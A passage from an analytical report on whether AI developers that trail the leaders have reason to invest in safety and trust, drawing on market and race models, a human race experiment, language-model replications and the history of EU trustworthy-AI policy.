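| The leader matches its trust score | 10 and 8 | 7 and 8 | None |
| The leader improves its trust score by one point | 10 and 5 | 7 and 8 | None |

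The trailing firm's share of buyers is 1 − *g*/*h*, where *g* is the capability gap and *h* is the firm's lead in trust. The share is zero if *g* is at least as large as *h*. The strategy therefore needs a moderate capability gap and an attribute that the leader can't easily copy. It is also fragile, and in the last row the leader wins back every buyer with a small improvement.

Some kinds of trustworthiness are much easier to copy than others. A leader can hire more testers or pay for another audit. It would find sovereign control harder to match, because an American company that opens a data centre in Paris is still subject to American law. A European developer therefore has a better reason to advertise sovereign control than thorough testing.

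Equal prices are a simplification. If both firms set their own prices and have no costs per buyer, the leader charges 2.33, the trailing firm charges 1.67, and the trailing firm's share of buyers rises from 25 to 42 per cent. A discount could also keep it in the market if the capability gap were wider. With a capability score of only 4, it could still win a sixth of buyers by charging 0.67 against the leader's 3.33.

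If the leader fully matches the trailing firm's trust score, the trailing firm can't keep its buyers by cutting its price. The leader could charge just under 3 and win every buyer, even if the trailing firm gave its system away. Averaged over the whole market, the leader's earnings per buyer would rise from 1.36 to almost 3, so matching is profitable if it costs less than about 1.64 per buyer. A partial improvement may not be profitable. If the leader raises its trust score only to 5, the trailing firm cuts its price to 1, and the leader's earnings fall to 1.33 per buyer.

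These results depend on the trust scores buyers believe the firms have. If buyers can't tell the firms apart on trust and give both a 6, the trailing firm wins no buyers at equal prices. If its true score is 4 but advertising convinces buyers it's an 8, it wins a quarter of the market without doing any extra safety work.

The example gives the motive claim some support. At equal prices, a small improvement in trust is worth three-quarters as much as an equal improvement in capability, because the buyer who is undecided between the two firms has a trust weight of 0.75. As the capability gap widens, the undecided buyer is someone who cares more about trust, so trust becomes more valuable relative to capability.

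The leader faces the same trade-off between trust and capability, since it is competing for the same undecided buyer. The trailing firm has a special reason to choose trust only if trust costs it less, relative to capability, than it costs the leader. That may be true when catching up on capability would take billions of euros that the firm can't raise. The safety work itself is less likely to be cheaper for the trailing firm.

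### Why the leader may be better placed to sell trust

Much safety work is a fixed cost, because testing a model before release costs about the same however many people later use it. If a testing programme costs €50 million, a leader with 10 million customers pays €5 per customer, while a trailing firm with 500,000 customers pays €100. The trailing firm's less capable model can do less harm and may need fewer tests, but the firm would have to cut its testing costs by 95 per cent to match the leader's cost per customer.

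The leader also has more to lose if customers catch it cheating. A firm with 20 times as many customers has roughly 20 times as much business at stake, but it doesn't save 20 times as much by secretly skipping the same test. A trailing firm that may soon close or sell itself has even less reason to protect its reputation, so its promises are less believable.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a similar difference in reputation but finds that newcomers can compete because they are allowed to be less safe, the opposite of the trust-branding story. In the paper's setup, two companies each train a simple statistical model and decide how much of their data to label for performance and how much for safety. More safety means somewhat worse performance. The established company has to meet a stricter safety threshold because the public and regulators watch it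 more closely.

The newcomer can then outperform the established company with limited data, even if the established company has unlimited data. When the established company's data is limited too, the amount the newcomer needs eventually grows more slowly than its rival's dataset. But the closer the two safety thresholds are, the more data the newcomer needs. A trailing company in this position benefits from being overlooked, and it could lose that advantage by publicizing its high safety standards.

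The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a particular trailing company. First, customers in the model reward performance, and safety matters only because a violation damages the company's reputation. If enough customers will pay for safety directly, as in the two-attribute example, the newcomer has a reason to invest more in safety. Second, the model takes the difference in scrutiny as given. A national champion that its government promotes as trustworthy may get more attention than its size would suggest.

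### Why the strongest sellers may not bother with signals

Even a highly trustworthy leader may not advertise its trustworthiness. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, noticed that people of average standing are often the most anxious to prove themselves, while those at the top don't bother. They called the top group's choice not to signal countersignalling, and showed that it can be rational when others have some additional information about quality.

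In their example, job applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer. The two better groups had good grades and can safely mention them, while the weakest group would have to lie and risk getting caught. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who recommends all of the strongest applicants, half of the middle group and none of the weakest.

Suppose the employer assumes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for a 900 or a 400, and so gets 650 on average. The strongest applicants get 900 by keeping quiet, because they can rely on their recommendation, and would get only 700 by mentioning their grades. Everyone therefore behaves as the employer expects. This still works if the recommendation is wrong a quarter of the time for the strongest and weakest applicants,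 because the strongest then get 712.5 on average by keeping quiet, which is still more than 700.

Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea with human subjects in 1995, in two games that differed only in whether the employer received this extra information. Subjects behaved almost identically in both games at first. Those in the strongest role then learned to countersignal often in the game with the extra information, but almost never did so in the other.

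A famous AI company might similarly skip a safety badge that lesser-known rivals display. Buyers who treat the badge as proof of trustworthiness would then overlook some of the best companies, and trust branding would be most common among firms in the middle. This could make trailing actors look unusually committed to safety when they simply need to prove themselves more.

But countersignalling requires the extra information to be about the quality in question. A leader's reputation for capability may reassure buyers about reliability, since they and others have used its products, but they can infer little from it about whether the company prevents misuse or catastrophe. Not every leader countersignals, either. Anthropic, for example, publishes a great deal about safety while ranking first on capability.

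Making the badge harder to earn could also lead the leaders to seek it again. In the job example, if good grades became too hard for middling applicants to earn, those applicants would stop showing grades, and the strongest would have to show theirs to stand out. An audit that only the most careful companies can pass may therefore attract companies that ignored an easier one.

### When accidents cost the businesses that use AI

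So far, buyers have rewarded safety because they value it. Many buyers of AI are businesses that build the model into their own products, and they may pay for safety because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If that happens, the agencies rather than the provider pay the fine or suffer the damage to their reputation.

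The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee for access, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to produce. The provider and the firms all improve safety by collecting data and training on it, and the cost of accidents falls as the amount of useful safety data grows. The provider's safety work helps every firm, while a firm's own work helps only that firm but fits its needs better.

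Each firm aims for a total amount of safety data given by

*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *λ* is the cost of another piece of data, *b* is the accident costs that training can remove, and *β* measures how quickly those costs fall as data accumulates. *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit of output rises. If the provider's work already gives the firm at least this much useful data, the firm adds none of its own.

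*A* is larger than the industry's total loss, because rivals pick up some of the sales that the firm loses. Similarly, a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it produces more and gains sales that its rivals lose. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If *β* is 1, the firm aims for about 50 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

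Competition can lead firms to invest more in safety than is best for industry profit and still reduce the amount they invest. In a more crowded market, each firm sells less, so it gains less from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 per cent. With enough firms, the provider may take over the safety work, because one investment benefits many clients.

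The provider may still invest too little because, although a safer model lets it charge higher fees, the firms keep some of the gain when they bargain. Suppose the provider gets half of the gain through a subscription fee, and its contribution to each firm's safety grows with the square root of the data it collects. While the firms are still doing safety work of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms make up the difference, which keeps the model just as safe but wastes money, since each firm repeats work the provider could have done once. They would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

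Tsoy's model suggests that a trailing provider has less reason than a leader to invest in safety, because the return on that work grows with the provider's number of clients. If this also holds in a market with several providers, then under the assumptions just described, a provider with a tenth of another's clients would collect about a hundredth as much safety data. Several trailing developers offer open-weight models. Firms that use one still have reason to do their own safety work, but they usually end up with less safety overall, because no provider earns fees by improving the model for all of them.

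The firms in Tsoy's model invest in safety because accidents hurt them, whether or not customers can see that work. By contrast, *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) finds that when customers can't judge quality before buying, competition for customers can remove the price premium that sustains high quality. Competition's effect on AI safety may therefore depend on whether an accident immediately costs the company money or only threatens a reputation that customers pay extra for.

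Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. These lower-impact errors become predictably rarer as developers add training data. In the model, companies also have no reason to prevent harm that never leads to a fine or lost business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competition can also discourage caution directly, since a company that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals.

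### Who gains from a minimum standard

Governments can require a minimum level of safety from every seller. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, extended Akerlof's argument about used cars and found that declining quality is a general danger when buyers know less than sellers. Minimum standards can benefit society in some of these markets, but Leland warned that an industry will probably set its own standards too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed about the general danger but found that a standard may or may not be worth having. For example, under different assumptions about sellers' costs, the market doesn't always supply too little quality.

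A standard can also improve products that already meet it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models a market in which a standard forces low-quality sellers to improve. This narrows the quality gap between them and high-quality sellers, which intensifies price competition. The high-quality sellers then improve their own products to widen the gap again. They can't fully restore it, so prices fall relative to quality and every consumer gains. The case for a standard is even stronger for safety products whose use also protects other people.

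The standard can reduce both sellers' revenue. In the numerical example based on Shaked and Sutton's model, raising the weaker product's quality from 4 to 4.5 while the better product stays at 5 halves the better firm's revenue and cuts the weaker firm's by more than half. Both firms were profiting from the difference in quality, which the standard reduces.

Ronnen's results depend on firms competing on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed instead that firms choose how much to sell and let the market set the price, and found that even a mild standard makes society as a whole worse off. Pezzino, in a University of Manchester discussion paper, studied three firms competing this way. A standard raised average quality but reduced the country's total welfare if all the firms were domestic. The welfare loss could become a gain if foreign firms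 were able to enter the market. The firms' nationality matters because a government that counts only domestic welfare ignores foreign firms' lost profits.

A legal standard can remove the main advantage of a trailing firm that sells trust. In the two-attribute example, a legal minimum trust score of 8 forces the leader to match the trailing firm on trust, and the trailing firm loses all its customers. The leader can charge more than before, so it may gain even after paying to comply. Most buyers also gain, because they get a more trustworthy system without giving up capability. Only the one-sixth of buyers who care least about trust lose, because the price rises by more than the improvement is worth to them. If complying is so expensive that the leader leaves the market, the trailing firm benefits, but buyers are left with the less capable system.

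A government that wants to help a weaker firm could instead restrict the stronger one. *Regulating quality by regulating quantity* supports this with a model in which limiting the established firm's output raises the industry's total welfare more than a general quality standard does. The limit shields the newcomer from price competition, which makes it more profitable for the newcomer to invest in quality. In AI, reserving some public contracts for domestic developers might have a similar effect, although the developers could spend the extra income on capability instead of safety.

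## What do race models and experiments predict about a trailing actor's safety?

In an ordinary market, a trailing firm can survive on the customers it has. But some companies and governments believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI will gain so much that ordinary sales hardly matter. In race models of this situation, the first to build the AI wins the prize, safety work slows whoever does it, and usually no buyer pays for that work.

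### How a trailing team makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

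Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without being overtaken, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

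With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to 0.05, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way and losing are both worth 0.05 to it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for losing.

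| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

In this example, the trailing team never builds its AI, but its willingness to cut corners still determines how safe the leader can be. A trailing team that is far behind poses no threat to the lead, so the leader takes every precaution. The danger is greatest when the trailing team has almost caught up.

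In the model, a trailing actor's promise to be safe could also help. If the second team could bind itself never to go below a safety level of 0.5, the leader could raise its own level from 0.25 to almost 0.7 and still win. The second team would gain too, because losing to a safer leader is worth 0.14 to it instead of 0.05. But once the leader had raised its safety level, the second team could win by going just below 0.5, so it would be tempted to break its promise. A statement of principles therefore wouldn't reassure the leader, though inspections or a binding treaty might.

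In Armstrong and colleagues' model, trailing teams are less safe when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With two teams and enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.33, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.11. The weaker team seldom wins, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous, and its low safety level seldom does any harm.

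More information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams' capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 62.5 per cent when neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and to 75 per cent when each knows both (full information). With five teams and full information, it is 87.5 per cent. Public benchmarks put today's AI developers closer to full information, although benchmarks don't show what unreleased models can do.

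Lower enmity makes the leader safer because the trailing team has less reason to fear defeat. Bova and colleagues studied lowering it with a "windfall clause", under which companies pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose the pledge covers half the winner's profits, and companies consider the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, enmity effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.4.

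### When a trailing state cuts corners

States can also use a risky technology while they are still behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, a trailing state that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. It will cut corners to gamble for an advantage if it is highly hostile and closer behind the leader.

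Both models imply that a trailing actor is least dangerous when it is far behind and friendly, but they differ on what happens when a hostile one catches up. In the race between teams, a smaller gap forces the leader to take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if a hostile and capable trailing state catches up, because that state had been taking risks to close the gap. Helping a trailing state could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on which side is taking the risks.

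On capability alone, China is closer to the dangerous case than Europe, which is much further behind. Hostility is harder to measure. A European government may dislike depending on American AI, but it would probably still much prefer an American success to a catastrophe.

Making the riskiest technologies safer can encourage competing states to use them when they had been holding back, which cancels some or all of the safety benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. A trailing state that shares its safety discoveries with everyone may therefore reduce the total risk by less than it expects.

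A trailing state might also be able to sell its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. But the leader gains little from the agreement if the trailing state could never have built the technology.

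An actor that sincerely believes it is more trustworthy than its rivals may have more reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of racing and *D* the damage from a disaster. If an actor thinks its own AI would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *q*, its gain from leading instead of following is

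*pV* − *I* + *D*(*p* − *q*).

Suppose *V* and *I* are both 50, *D* is 100 and *p* is 0.9. If the actor thinks its rival is equally safe, it expects to lose 5 by racing, so it stays out. If it puts the rival's chance at 0.7, it expects to gain 15 by racing. The belief has this effect even if it is false, and two rivals can each believe they are the safer one. A government that persuades itself, as well as its customers, that its AI is uniquely trustworthy could race harder as a result.

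### When the trailing firm races and the leader waits

It isn't always reckless for a trailing firm to race. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to.

In this model, each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed *g*, whatever the firms do. If the more capable firm's AI advances beyond what society can handle safely, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that gap widens.

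The firms can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The trailing firm always races at full speed. The leader may race for a while, but it can then pause until the safety threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed *g*. The trailing firm adds no danger by racing, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. Its speed also gives the leader more reason to wait, since a slower rival would take longer to catch up.

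Whether the firms pace or race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk.

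| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and lasting pacing fails |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, while unconditional racing fails |

In the middle range, the leader's caution depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the rival will keep racing whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader can wait. A trailing firm's most useful promise is therefore about how it will behave once it has caught up.

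Secrecy makes that promise harder to trust, because companies use their newest models internally before they release them. A firm that secretly races for time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5, six months of hidden racing creates a lead worth three months of full-speed development. At some intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if these hidden periods are short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten them.

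The firms in this model can invest in safety only by accepting delay. They can't hire safety researchers or test more thoroughly, so the model doesn't predict whether a trailing company would spend less on that work.

### What one careful competitor can achieve

Adding a competitor can make a race more dangerous even if the newcomer is no worse than the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives.

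When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that level. A government that funds a national champion therefore can't assume that a richer competitor will be safer. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious public developer entering the race improves welfare in some circumstances.

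Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gave illustrative numbers for a similar problem. Three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. If a common rule limited the computing power each lab used for capabilities research, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the level of risk.

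In Gan's model, if every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of the baseline 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 per cent, because the labs would keep racing. A trailing company could therefore increase its safety budget fivefold and still reduce the danger far less than a shared speed limit would.

Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule, since the other labs slow down only part of the way. Publishing capability findings could work better, but only if all labs did so immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Trailing developers can't bring this about by publishing their models' weights while the leaders keep their findings private.

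### What happened when people played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It paired participants recruited online. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.

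| Participant's choice | Participant's payoff if the rival chose Safe | Participant's payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants who tied faced the same risk, while losers faced none.

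These rules make a little risk very attractive. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each ends with 59 units, but a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright with 110.4 units if there is no setback. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the average payoff is about 99.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that their general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would predict their behaviour in the race. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble didn't significantly predict what they did in the race.

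The researchers later added the 10 per cent condition, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more often than at either higher level, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for other factors.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. In the full regression, being one step further ahead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (*p* = 0.048), which is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level. Without a control for the participant's first choice, the estimated reduction was 0.238 (*p* = 0.113), which isn't significant.

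Both estimates apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Combining the coefficients from the full regression gives a different answer for other situations.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the log-odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

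A negative number means that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often. After choosing Unsafe, participants were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, the opposite of what the title suggests. Participants chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so both players chose Safe in only a minority of rounds. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, the estimated effect of being ahead on choosing Unsafe was slightly positive.

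In these regressions, the rival's last choice was a better predictor than race position. If a participant last chose Safe, is level with the rival and has an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance rises to about 65 per cent when the rival has just chosen Unsafe instead of Safe. Being half a step behind, the gap that one Unsafe choice creates, raises it only to about 54 per cent. In the preregistered regression, which allowed for differences between pairs, the participant's own last choice was the strongest predictor, and the effects of the rival's choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

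Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, but this follows from the rules. Every player moved at least one step per round, so only extra Unsafe choices could put someone ahead. The difference doesn't show that leaders are naturally less careful.

The same rule may hide some of the effect of falling behind. People who like choosing Unsafe tend to be ahead and to choose it again, which makes leaders look riskier. Controlling for the first choice removes part of this problem and moves the estimate in the direction the title suggests. A better test would randomly give some participants a head start.

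The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people who fall behind after a careful round become less careful, but the word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal. They also fitted a model of how strategies spread, which reproduced the differences between risk levels without any strategy that depends on race position.

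The design also gives trailing players an unusual reason to take risks. Choosing Unsafe always earns a player 1.4 units more in that round, and the player faces no setback unless they catch up. A trailing AI company that causes an accident could lose customers or face a lawsuit even if it never takes the lead. The experiment had no outside victims and no buyers who might pay for safety.

### Language models in the same game

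Experiments with language models don't clearly replicate this result. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same game and versions with three to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

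The researchers also checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to label their answers, sometimes changed their later choices even though the rules stayed the same. A model's choice of Unsafe in this game is therefore poor evidence of its general attitude to safety, and even weaker evidence of how managers at a trailing company would behave.

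### Why race models and market models disagree

In market models, safety can benefit a trailing firm because some buyers value it or because accidents cost the firm's clients money. Most race models leave out both effects. In Gan's model, for example, labs can use computing power to serve customers, but their payoffs don't include those services.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modeled a race with both sales and a final prize. In each round, companies share sales worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and a safe company pays a cost of 1. Buyers may find out that a company is unsafe, in which case it sells nothing that round. If they never find out, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the payoffs are exactly those in the experiment.

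If we ignore the final prize and the risk of disaster, safety is then the better strategy against a safe rival when buyers discover unsafe work more than about 58 per cent of the time. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is about 43 per cent. Buyers might discover unreliable answers that often, but probably not poor preparation for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The length of the race determines how much those sales matter. The final prize is 10,000, which is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, so sales of 4 are almost irrelevant. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and sales far outweigh it. Two companies with the same capability gap could make opposite choices about safety because one expects the race to end soon and the other doesn't.

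Competition can also push the same company to prevent some harms and neglect others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, since that work also improves the product. But it concludes that leading companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, citing reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are about leading companies, so they don't show that trailing companies are worse.

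Market models fit a company like Mistral better than race models do, because it is far from the frontier and sells control and continuity to businesses. They predict that it will invest in what its customers can notice. Race models better fit a Chinese laboratory that is a few months behind and hopes to take the lead, at least for safety work that would delay a release. Even for such a laboratory, the prediction depends on whether its managers believe that being first is worth much more than being a close second.

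A bloc like the European Union doesn't fit either type of model neatly, since it regulates and buys AI as well as funding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a trade-off between advancing domestic AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting such measures. That pressure should be weaker for a bloc that is too far behind to win. But in the full-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so if China is second, Europe's restraint wouldn't make an American leader any safer.

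Market models are a better guide than race models for a small state that mainly buys AI. Such a state can demand evidence of reliability or privacy before it signs a contract, which directly affects a seller's income. It has no position in the race to give up, so it can influence the race mainly by helping to negotiate and monitor a rule that binds the leading countries and companies.

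## Did the European Union choose trustworthy AI because it was behind?

The European Union has promoted trust as a competitive advantage in AI since 2018. Its officials knew from the start that Europe was behind in investment, so it is plausible that they promoted trust for that reason. But when they wrote about the lag, they usually proposed more funding to fix it, and they gave other reasons for promoting trust.

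### What officials wrote about trust and the lag

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018, a month before the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. The strategy describes the GDPR as a major step for building trust and states that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge".

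The European Commission admitted that Europe was "behind in private investments in AI". Private investment in Europe was €2.4–3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission concluded that the EU had to invest more, and called for at least €20 billion of public and private money by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year after that. A news report from the time, Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, describes the same reasoning.

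Officials also saw strengths, and they didn't write as if Europe had given up on competing in the technology itself. European factories made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and Europe had 32 of the top 100 institutions for citations of AI research, compared with 30 in the United States.

The idea of a brand came from the 52 outside experts on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". They expected ethics to help European companies by winning users' trust, but they also wrote that Europe could broadcast its ethical approach only "when competitive at global level". They thought competitiveness had to come first, whereas the claim that the EU chose trustworthy AI because it was behind treats trust as a substitute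 for capability. In the final version of April 2019, they changed "brand" to "approach".

The European Commission kept the commercial argument in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it wrote that the ethical approach "aims at building a competitive advantage for European AI companies". Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, made the same point in a statement quoted in the news story *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). The reporter, not Ansip, connected the guidelines to a European AI sector that had "fallen behind" China and the United States. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, also liked the idea, and its *AI Ethic Guidelines published* mentions "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" as a common label that might help companies in global markets.

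The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called the need for trustworthy technology "a chance for Europe". It argued from strength, pointing to Europe's attachment to values and its record of making safe products such as aircraft and medical equipment. It again responded to the investment gap by calling for more investment.

They also chose figures that made the gap look smaller. They took the top of the 2016 range for Europe (€3.2 billion) and the bottom of the range for North America (€12.1 billion), a ratio of about 4 to 1. The opposite choice would have given almost 8 to 1. If officials had wanted to present trust as the answer to a lag, they would have had little reason to play the lag down.

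The AI Act of 2024 turned much of this programme into law. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The article also mentions innovation, but not foreign competitors.

By October 2025, the emphasis had changed. In the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), officials worried that only 13.5 per cent of European businesses used AI. They proposed an "AI first policy", which encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI when solving problems. The section on trust is mostly about helping companies comply with the AI Act, for example through a help desk. Officials still wanted Europe's most advanced models to be trustworthy, but the models' purpose was to strengthen sovereignty and competitiveness.

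The most direct link between trust and Europe's lag is in a press release from the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society and advises the EU's lawmakers. The Committee's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), an opinion that members approved by 212 votes to none, asked for trustworthy AI and for quality seals in particular sectors. It didn't call trust a competitive advantage or mention that Europe was behind. The Committee's press office added both points, writing that Europe was "lagging far behind" and should make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths in a race "driven by speed and scale".

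Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made a similar argument at the Committee's debate. Reddel noted that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users while Europe's best models had a few million, and hoped Europe could repeat in AI the success of dependable products such as Airbus aircraft and ASML's chip-making machines. But ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Its customers don't have to give up performance to get reliability, so its success doesn't show that reliability can make up for weaker technology.

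### Other reasons for promoting trust

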